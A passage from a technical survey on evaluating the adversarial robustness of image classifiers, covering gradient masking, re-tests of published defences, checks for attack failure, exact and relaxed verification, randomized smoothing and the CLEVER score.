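AutoAttack reduces only the surrogate and search parts of the gap, and recent work has mostly looked at how to do the same with less computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, which gave robust accuracies about half a point above those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the full AutoAttack. That difference is acceptable for a quick check but too large for ranking networks with similar robustness. In Robey and colleagues' test of nine networks, several that are adjacent in rank differ by less than half a point.

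Scionis and colleagues also compared their sets of minimum-distance attacks with AutoAttack over whole curves, on the same 13 test networks. AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 queries per image at a single limit. The table gives the number of networks on which each set came at least as close to the best-known curve as AutoAttack did.

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 |
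| L2 | 12 | 12 |
| L-infinity | 9 | 10 |

Under L2, the smallest set was already stronger than AutoAttack on almost every network, with little more than half of AutoAttack's maximum number of queries. Under L-infinity, the norm most of the tested networks were trained for, the extra 8,000 queries made the attack stronger than AutoAttack on only one more network.

How the sets divide their queries is also relevant to the choice between longer runs and more restarts. Scionis and colleagues built the sets step by step, each time adding the queries that brought the largest improvement per query. In the largest L-infinity set, 8,700 of the 12,000 queries went to random restarts. The first run of each APGD variant stopped at 700 queries, or 350 steps, although the rules allowed 1,000. The best recipe depended on the norm. The procedure used 4,700 queries on runs aimed at particular wrong classes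 under L2, but only 100 under L-infinity.

The scores are all high. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack reached 98.3% to 99.7% of the best-known result on the 13 networks, and the largest set reached 99.1% to 99.9%. But the best-known result is only the best that the attacks in the pool achieved, so an error that they all miss doesn't affect any score.

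## Finding out whether the attack has failed

If an attack finds few errors, the model may be robust or the search may be weak, and the attack error can be the same in both cases. Uesato and colleagues introduced obscurity, the adversarial risk minus the attack error, to describe how the two cases differ. A larger test set would not distinguish them. Ordinary test error converges to the true error rate as the sample grows, but attack error converges to a value that is lower than the adversarial risk by exactly the obscurity.

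Nobody can compute R(ε) for a large network, so its obscurity is also unknown, but a second attack can give a lower bound on the obscurity. If one attack finds errors for 10% of images and another for 75%, the network's obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before running an attack, whether it would find errors if they existed. That question is often easier to answer than whether errors do exist. For example, an attack that follows gradients will do badly on a model without useful gradients.

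### How gradients become useless

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the errors the attack is meant to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes: steps without a usable derivative, randomness, and very long computations.

Rounding is the simplest step without a usable derivative. Suppose the 100-feature classifier rounds 50 of its features to two decimal places before adding everything up. This hardly changes the sum, so the adversarial risk at ε = 0.2 is still about 50%. But the rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack that starts from the original input moves only the other 50 features, and its attack error is 15.9%. The rounding therefore adds obscurity, a gap of 34 percentage points between the adversarial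 risk and the attack error, but practically no robustness.

Real defences have used the same effect. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of bits, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the brightness to 0.67 changes none of the bits. Uesato and colleagues note that anyone can remove a classifier's gradients by making it return a label instead of probabilities, which corrects none of its errors.

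Randomness makes gradients unreliable in a different way. One defence enlarges each image by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size, which gives about 12,500 possible combinations. A gradient computed for one combination may be wrong for the next. The defence's inventors tested it with an attack on 21 fixed combinations and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues attacked the average over random combinations and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. They counted an image as an error only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times, so an unlucky combination can't explain the result.

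In a long computation, the gradient is a product of many slopes. If each of 100 steps halves it, it shrinks by a factor of about 10^30. PixelDefend, a defence that repeatedly adjusts an image to make it more probable under a generative model, has this problem.

Rounding can also make gradients vanish. Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced, and divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training. At test time the division stops, so a temperature of 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger. As in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 1,000, the computer then usually rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero.

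The original results for distillation overstated its robustness because raising the temperature also damaged the attack used to test it. On handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. A steady decline like this is normally good evidence that a defense works. However, Carlini and Wagner used losses that don't depend on the vanished gradients and found an error for every image they tried.

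The attacks had no distance limit and should always succeed eventually, so their 100% success rate is less informative than the distances they needed. For the easiest wrong label, the average L2 distance on the digits was 1.36 without distillation and 1.7 with it. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Distillation may have helped slightly, but far less than the original success rates implied.

### Five defences tested again

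Uesato and colleagues re-tested four defences that they expected to be obscured, along with adversarial training (training on attacked images), which they did not expect to be. They first repeated an attack from each original evaluation under common conditions, so some starting figures differ from the published ones. They then ran stronger attacks on 1,000 random test images per defence, or 100 for PixelDefend because of the computation required.

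| Defence | Data and L-infinity limit | Earlier attack | Robust accuracy, earlier attack | Robust accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG image compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | Images made for the undefended network | 15% | 0% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | Images made for the undefended network | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | Attack on 21 fixed patterns | 36% | about 1% |
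| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | One-step attack on the undefended network | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 47% | no meaningful change |

For JPEG compression and PixelDefend, the stronger attack was SPSA, which needs no gradients from the model because it estimates them by comparing the model's outputs at nearby points. For random resizing, the stronger attack used gradients but resampled the randomness at each step.

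The denoiser is an ordinary neural network placed in front of the classifier, and gradients pass through both, so there was no gradient masking. The earlier attack failed because it targeted the classifier alone, and the denoiser can remove changes that would fool the classifier. Attacking the two together reduced the accuracy to zero. The denoiser had won a public competition in which attackers had no access to the defences, so it was useful against that kind of adversary, but the 75% accuracy did not measure adversarial risk.

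They also tested a detector that flags images to which a generative model gives a low probability. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of the attacked images when the attack was not designed to evade it, but none when the attack was.

The PixelDefend figure is the least precise in the table because it comes from 100 images. Ten survived the attack, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 17%. But Athalye and colleagues independently reached 9% with a different attack.

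Uesato and colleagues picked examples that they expected to fail, so we can infer little from the four failures about how common obscurity is among defences in general. The failures are good evidence, though, that one can often predict obscurity from a model's design before testing it.

### What the adversarial training result shows

Adversarial training involves no rounding, randomness or long loops, but a network could still develop misleading gradients. Training against a one-step attack can cause this. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network, for example, misclassified more images when the attack used another network's gradients than when it used the digit network's own. Bastani and colleagues also found that training on the errors from one search can improve resistance mainly to that search.

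To look for a subtler version of this effect, Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD. The network's robust accuracy was 51% under SPSA, compared with 47% under PGD. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. That is about two images out of 1,000, or 0.4% of the roughly 470 that PGD had missed.

SPSA compares points a small but finite distance apart, so tiny ripples in the loss that would distort the gradient should affect it less. If such ripples had caused PGD's failures, SPSA should have succeeded on many of the images that PGD missed. The two attacks also ended with similar loss values, and therefore similar margins, on almost every image.

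PGD and SPSA both climb the same loss in small steps from a nearby starting point, so both would miss an error in an isolated region of the ball. SPSA was the weaker attack on this network, failing on about 42 images where PGD succeeded. The combined attack error of 53.2% is still only a lower bound, and Uesato and colleagues call the comparison far from conclusive.

Later results suggest that the remaining gap was small. Athalye and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 47% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and could not refute the original claims for it. AutoAttack later lowered the figure to 44.0%, a three-point drop that matters in a ranking but is much smaller than the denoiser's 75-point drop.

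### Seven of nine, then thirteen of thirteen

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that argued for robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh, Defense-GAN, to 55%. One of the six was a detection method that its inventors had not intended as a defence. The other two papers used adversarial training, and their claims held.

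The original paper on thermometer encoding already contained evidence that its attack was too weak. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% against an attack with full access to the model, but only 67% against images made for another network. Full access can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, so the full-access attack must have missed errors. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the weak attack was also used to generate the training examples.

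The obvious remedy was to design an attack for each new defence, called an adaptive attack. Almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one below the reported figure, often to that of an undefended model. This showed that including an adaptive attack in a paper was weak evidence that its numbers were right, though not that every published defence was broken, since the 13 were chosen to illustrate different ideas.

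The attacks failed for different reasons. One group had evaluated a detector with its own version of PGD, which omitted the usual rescaling of the gradient, so the attack hardly changed the image where the gradient was tiny. It succeeded on 8.5% of images with a cross-entropy loss but on more than 32% with a margin loss, and this gap, much larger than usual, was the clue that something was wrong. In another case, the defence randomly deleted pixels and reconstructed the image, but the attack computed each gradient from only one random deletion. Averaging the gradient over 40 deletions lowered the defence's accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone.

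Some attacks optimized the wrong objective. One defence has a separate detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its inventors tested it with an attack that maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. Raising both by 4 increases the attack's objective from 3 to 7, but the answer is still right. Even a perfect optimizer may therefore fail to cause an error. Cross-entropy has the same kind of mismatch with the attacker's goal when there are more than two classes.

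Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive because it was simple, used adversarial training, and had been evaluated with both standard attacks and a purpose-built one. With a better attack objective, they reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%, and a related version's from 30% to 11%. Running their attack for twice as many steps with ten restarts lowered the figures by only one more point. They thought a much larger drop was unlikely, but acknowledged that their evidence was empirical.

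### Checks on the attack

Comparing an attack's results under different conditions can reveal that it has failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects checks that would have exposed mistakes in earlier evaluations. The table lists the main ones.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | Many steps find at least as many errors | The longer search gets stuck or overshoots |
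| Increase ε | The attack error never falls | The search fails in the larger ball |
| Remove the limit | The attack succeeds on every image | The search can't reach errors that certainly exist |
| Double the number of steps | Almost no new errors | The search stopped too early |
| Run a search without gradients | Almost no errors that the gradient attack missed | The gradients are misleading |
| Use images made for a similar, undefended model | Fewer errors than a direct attack | The direct attack is weak |
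| Try many random changes | No errors that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack is very weak |
| Fix the defence's random choices | The attack succeeds | The attack has a fault unrelated to randomness |
| Attack a model known to be weak | The attack succeeds | The attack or its code is faulty |

Some of these expectations follow from the definition of risk. Every error found at a small ε also exists at any larger ε, so if the attack error falls as ε grows, the attack has missed errors that it could already reach. With no limit on ε, an adversary can replace any image with one from another class, so an error exists for every image unless the classifier gives the same answer for all inputs.

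The definition also limits how high a credible robust accuracy can be. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one answer. With ten equally common classes, that answer is wrong for 90% of the originals, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%, and a higher measured figure means the attack has failed.

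Other expectations are rules of thumb. A gradient-free attack usually does worse than a gradient attack because it has less information, but it may succeed by chance on a few images where the gradient attack fails. It is therefore best to compare attacks image by image. In the adversarial training experiment, the averages of 47% and 51% would not have shown that only SPSA succeeded on two of the images.

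The classifier that rounds half its features shows how much a partial set of checks can miss. The gradient attack moves only half the features, so for every ε its error equals the true risk at ε/2.

| ε | Gradient attack error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 97.7% |
| 0.8 | 97.7% | almost 100% |

The attack can move only 50 of the 100 features, but its results look normal. The attack error rises smoothly with ε and approaches 100%, extra steps don't change it once those 50 features have reached their limits, and random changes cause far fewer errors. A gradient-free search could expose the problem, as could changes computed on a copy of the model without the rounding, because both can move all 100 features.

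If another search finds an error inside the ball that the main attack missed, the main attack's result was too low. Passing the checks never proves that the result is correct, because all the searches may miss the same errors. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and warn against following it mechanically. They note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not satisfy every item.

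### Letting software run the checks

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of this work. Their software monitors the attack and raises a warning if

- the gradient is zero or the software can't compute it;
- tiny random changes to the input make the loss jump;
- the attack passed through an error but returned a later point that the model gets right;
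- the loss was still improving in the last ten steps;
- the changed image fools a stand-in model but not the real one;
- the attack fails even without a distance limit.

The third warning came from a fault in the four most popular Python attack libraries, whose PGD implementations returned the last point they reached, even if an earlier one was an error. In one re-evaluation, this fault had discarded valid errors for 33% of the images.

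They tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each, and fixed the attack whenever an indicator gave a warning. The table also includes APGD, the self-adjusting attack used in AutoAttack, with two losses. All figures are robust accuracies.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits ratio | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
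| Activations that keep only the largest values | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on stability under noise | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with an added layer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

APGD adjusts its own step size, which was enough to break the ensemble, whose inventors had run PGD for only ten steps. Against the detector, one version of APGD left robust accuracy at 68% and the other left it at 3%. An evaluator who ran only the weaker version would have overestimated the detector's robustness, much as the original evaluation did. The repaired attack did best or nearly best in every case, but repairing it took human judgement, because Pintor and colleagues' software can detect that an attack has the wrong objective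 but a person has to find a better one.

Six of these defences had evaluations already known to be wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect familiar faults, but not how often they miss new ones. The indicators raised no warnings for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. But when Pintor and colleagues tested six more recent robust networks, the unlimited attack failed on two to five of ten images for five of the networks and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations were unreliable. This conclusion seems too strong for the first five, because the warning proves that the search can get stuck somewhere, but not that it missed errors within the much smaller limit of 8/255.

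### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The pattern has continued with newer defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It lists adversarial training as an exception, though one that scales poorly and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

Diffusion-based purification is a recent example. This defence adds noise to an image, then removes it before classification using a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise step by step. The defence combines randomness with a long computation, two of the causes of masking that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review with accompanying test software, reports that a 2025 re-evaluation by Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps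 and sampled too few random draws. When both faults were corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence purified each image several times and took a majority vote. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws per evaluation.

Adversarial training can also produce masked gradients. Talluri's review also covers 2025 work by Li and colleagues on TRADES, a popular variant that balances clean and adversarial loss. Under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting, TRADES masked gradients and inflated robustness estimates. A result like SPSA's 0.2% therefore applies only to the network tested, and a network trained with other settings needs its own check.

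The path of an attack may not reveal whether its final result is trustworthy. Durgule found that loss curves did not distinguish two robustly trained networks. The similarity in direction between successive gradients didn't distinguish them either, although stable directions are a natural sign of a smooth loss and might be expected to separate strong networks from weak ones. The step at which the first error occurs separated the two networks better, but it can't reveal obscurity because an image on which the attack fails has no such step.

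Talluri reports that the new automated screening software was right about gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. This figure reflects false alarms but not misses, so software that flagged only the most obvious cases could score 92% and still pass most masked models.

AI agents may be able to do more, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks could not be automated, since no single strategy worked on all of the 13 defences they studied. A 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others tested how well language-model agents could write such attacks. According to Talluri's summary, the best agent succeeded on 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success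 on real code.

Those are early results from models that have since been replaced, but even 13% counts against the strictest reading of the 2020 claim. Talluri attributes the gap to the complexity of real code, with its many libraries and versions. Human evaluators have had the same trouble. Carlini and colleagues reported in their 2019 guide that Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them, which is one reason they urge researchers to release their code and trained models. When an agent breaks a defence, anyone can verify the resulting errors. But an agent with a 21% success rate usually fails, so the most likely explanation for any one failure may be the agent's own limits rather than the strength of the defence.

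## Proving that no error exists within the allowed change

Attacks can only raise the lower bound on adversarial risk. An upper bound requires certificates. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the right label at every point in the perturbation set of a particular input. An input with a certificate can't add to the risk, so on any set of test inputs

share with an error found ≤ share with an error in the ball ≤ 1 − share with a certificate.

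The middle quantity is the adversarial risk on the tested inputs. (Estimating the risk for all inputs from a sample is a separate, statistical problem.)

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed lower and upper bounds on the adversarial risk of a digit network trained on attacked images. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, they found errors for 4.21% of the MNIST test images and certificates for 92.79%. The other 3% are undecided because the search neither found an error nor proved that none exists in the time allowed. The adversarial risk on the test set is therefore between 4.21% and 7.21%. Papers could report the same network's accuracy as 95.8% (robust accuracy, which counts undecided images as safe) or 92.8% (certified accuracy, which counts them as errors).

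### Bounds for a network with two ReLUs

Suppose the input is a single number x. The original input is 0, and the adversary can move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The network computes the score

s(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and gives the right answer when the score is positive. One of the ReLUs is always 0 and the other equals |x|, so the lowest score is 0.5, at x = −1 and x = 1. The ball contains no error. In a large network there is no such shortcut, and a verifier needs a general method.

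Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each quantity separately. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct, but it is negative, so it does not prove that no error exists. The score could reach −0.5 only if both ReLUs output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is at least 0, ReLU(−x) is 0 and the score is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The same bound holds if x is at most 0, and the two cases cover the whole ball.

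A linear relaxation reaches the same result without splitting. If a ReLU's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its graph never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Here the lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). The lines add up to 1 for every x, so the two ReLUs add up to at most 1 and the score is at least 0.5.

The relaxation is exact here, but often it is not. A second network has the score 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), which is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.1. At that point, the line for ReLU(x) is at 0.75 while ReLU(x) itself is 0.5, so the relaxation gives a bound of −0.15. Splitting on the sign of x makes the bound exact, because ReLU(x) is 0 in one half and x in the other.

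| Method | Bound for the first network | Bound for the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Split on the sign of x, then relaxation | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The strongest current verifiers combine relaxation and splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute a relaxation and stop if it proves the property. If not, they split the problem in two, for example into the on and off cases of one ReLU, and try again on each part.

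### Exact verification

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Interval arithmetic and relaxations are sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers can decide every input given enough time, though the number of cases to check can grow exponentially.

The 2017 proofs about networks with 300 ReLUs used a solver called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex allows its trial solutions to violate some of the ReLU equations, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if the repairs keep failing.

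Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU by an on-off switch. Let z be the ReLU's input, which lies between l and u, let y be its output, and let the switch a be 0 or 1. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. If a may also take values between 0 and 1, the constraints allow any y up to the straight line used in the relaxation. A solver can therefore start with the relaxation and fix a at 0 or 1 only where necessary.

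A ReLU needs no switch if its input can't change sign within the ball. Tjeng and colleagues first compute quick interval bounds on each ReLU's input, then use linear programming to tighten the bounds only where the sign is still in doubt. In an MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of only 312 remained in doubt at ε = 0.1. The number in doubt predicts the running time better than the size of the network does. For example, they tested two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained to minimize a provable bound on the loss had 121 ReLUs in doubt and took 3.5 seconds per image. The one trained on attacked images had 546 in doubt and took 136 seconds. At finding minimum distances, their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

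### How close attacks come to the true minimum

Benchmarks such as AttackBench compare an attack with the best distances that any attack has found, while a complete verifier can find the true minimum. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a digit network with 24 ReLUs per layer, small enough for Reluplex to verify, and trained a second version on attacked images. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten MNIST images towards each of the nine wrong labels, giving 90 cases per network and norm. They then used Reluplex to search for a closer input with the same wrong label, and narrowed the minimum distance to within 0.001 by binary search.

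| Network and norm | Cases finished, out of 90 | Average attack distance | Average proven minimum | Average improvement per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Trained on attacked images, L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Trained on attacked images, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The six finished cases in the third row are too few to support a conclusion. The other rows suggest that the attack was good but not perfect. The averages leave out every case on which Reluplex ran out of time, and nobody knows how the attack did on those.

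An average gap of 12% can matter when risk is measured at a fixed limit ε. If an attack overestimates every distance by 12%, the error it finds at ε equals the true risk at ε/1.12. For the 100-feature classifier at ε = 0.2, the measured error would be 41.5% when the true risk is 50%.

In many cases the nearest error was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest error. Random starting steps didn't help much, but a small step towards the known nearest error did. Restarts alone may therefore not fix such failures, because the attacker doesn't know which direction to try.

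The same experiment provides the proof that the attack-based evidence for adversarial training lacked. In the 35 L-infinity cases that finished on both networks, training on attacked images raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can overturn this result for those cases, but it concerns one tiny network. In seven of the 35 cases, the training reduced the minimum distance, by 13% on average.

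Tjeng and colleagues made the comparison at fixed limits on the whole MNIST test set. They used four networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different limit with a method that minimizes a provable bound. Their verifier determined whether each image had an error within the limit, so the fourth column gives the exact adversarial risk on the test set.

| ε | Clean error | PGD attack error | Exact adversarial risk | Upper bound from earlier certificates |
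|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

One can calculate the obscurity of these networks exactly. It rises from 0.3 percentage points at ε = 0.1 to 9.8 at ε = 0.4. PGD was most likely to miss an error when the image's minimum distance was close to the limit.

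### Loose certificates

The last column of that table is too high by as much as 13.5 points, even though the networks were trained to minimize the same kind of bound that produced the certificates. Relaxations can give much looser bounds on networks without such training. Tjeng and colleagues compared the lower bounds proven by several incomplete verifiers with the exact minimum distances for 100 MNIST images. In the L-infinity norm, the best lower bound was on average less than half the true distance. A network that withstands every change up to 0.1 might therefore receive a certificate only up to 0.05.

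A low certified accuracy can thus have two causes, a fragile network or a weak proof method. Comparing two networks by their certificates can mislead if one was trained to suit the verifier and the other was not. The network trained on attacked images has the same architecture as the first network in the table, but 3% of its images are undecided, so its risk lies between 4.21% and 7.21%. It may be slightly lower than the first network's 4.38% or much higher.

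Evaluators can pool certificates as they pool attacks, counting an input as safe if any sound method proves it safe. This can help even when one method is complete, because that method may run out of time. On one network, Tjeng and colleagues' solver reached its 20-minute time limit on 372 images that an older relaxation had certified.

### Randomized smoothing

All of these methods analyze the network layer by layer, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predicted labels. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which assigns x the label that f gives most often to copies of x with random noise added. The noise on each number in the input is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

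Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for g in the L2 norm. If f gives the most common label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, then g's answer can't change within the radius

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Since p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, a simpler and slightly weaker version is r = σΦ⁻¹(p₁), as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes. With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

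The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels. In that arrangement, f gives the common label to everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the noise leaves x on that side 90% of the time, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. An adversary who moves x straight to the boundary reduces the probability to 50%, at which point g's answer is about to change. By the theorem, no other arrangement with the same 90% probability at x lets an adversary succeed with a smaller change.

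The sign-of-the-sum classifier from the 100-feature example has such a boundary. An input whose features add up to 20 is an L2 distance of 20/10 = 2 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes the sum by a random amount with standard deviation 5, so the label stays the same with probability Φ(4), and the certified radius is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

In practice, p₁ is unknown for a neural network, so the evaluator classifies many noisy copies of the input and calculates a lower confidence bound on p₁. If all 1,000 copies in the example get the right label, p₁ is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23 instead of 2. Certifying a larger radius at that confidence would require more samples.

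The guarantee covers only g, so someone who certifies g but deploys f, to avoid classifying many noisy copies of every input, has no certificate for the deployed system. The theorem also guarantees only that g's prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) therefore defines the certified radius for inputs that g classifies correctly, and only those inputs can lower the upper bound on corrupted-instance risk.

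In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence was feasible on that dataset. Within that radius, an adversary who changes all 150,528 values in an ImageNet input equally can move each by only 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of 1/255. An L2 certificate of this size therefore can't rule out errors at the L-infinity limits of 2/255 or more that many evaluations use.

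### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score for networks that were too large for the verifiers of the time. It starts from a theorem. Let m(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of some other class. If m is 2 at the original input and the norm of its gradient never exceeds 4 nearby, then m can't fall to zero within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. In general, the distance from x to the nearest point where m is zero is at least m(x)/L, where L, the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest gradient norm in a ball around x. This holds provided that m(x)/L is no larger than the ball's radius. For L2 distances the norm is the gradient's ordinary length, and for L-infinity distances it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

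This argument gives a certificate if we have a proven upper limit on L. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives such a limit, but it is often very loose. In the first two-ReLU network, each of the two layers can stretch a distance by a factor of up to √2, so L is at most 2. The score at x = 0 is 1.5, which proves that there is no error within 0.75. The nearest error is actually 1.5 away, because the true L is 1.

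CLEVER estimates L from random samples instead.

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball around the input, and compute the norm of the gradient of m at each.
2. Keep the largest norm.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which takes 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a curve to the 500 maxima, and use its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a big sample behaves. If the gradient norm has a finite maximum, the sample maxima should roughly follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper endpoint. Weng and colleagues tested this fit on several networks and could rarely reject it. But the test uses only the sampled gradients, so it can't detect a small, steep region that the samples missed.

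If the estimate of L is too low, the score is too high, and this happened in some of the original results. A true lower bound can never exceed the distance of an error that an attack has found, but the L2 score did so for 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues noted that these differences were fairly small. The difference was large on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer. With the easiest wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.599, while the Carlini-Wagner attack found errors at an average distance of 0.262.

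Goodfellow (2018) made the best-known criticism in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objecting that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary, vulnerable network. The gradient is then zero at almost every sampled point, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score. The theorem does not strictly apply to a function with jumps, but it does apply if each jump is replaced by a very steep, narrow ramp, and random points will still almost never land on a ramp.

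Partial masking would be harder to notice because the score would look plausible. In the 100-feature classifier that rounds 50 of its features, for example, the sampled gradients are nonzero only for the other 50, so the estimate of L is 50 instead of about 100. For an input whose sum is 20, the L-infinity score is 20/50 = 0.4, twice the true distance of about 0.2.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that their score is for network designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. Their method computes the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged. On a 121-layer ImageNet network, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without any defence, 0.102 with pixels rounded to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer raised the score.

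The reply addresses the staircase example but not the general objection. A designer has to know that masking is present, and training can produce it unintentionally. Goodfellow had already accepted that the score may be reasonable when the user can remove the cause of masking, but he was concerned that users otherwise get no warning. Even without masking, CLEVER remains an estimate. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise describes it as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. A CLEVER score far below the best attack distance may justify looking for a better attack, but it can't serve as the upper bound on adversarial risk.

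### What verifiers can handle in 2026

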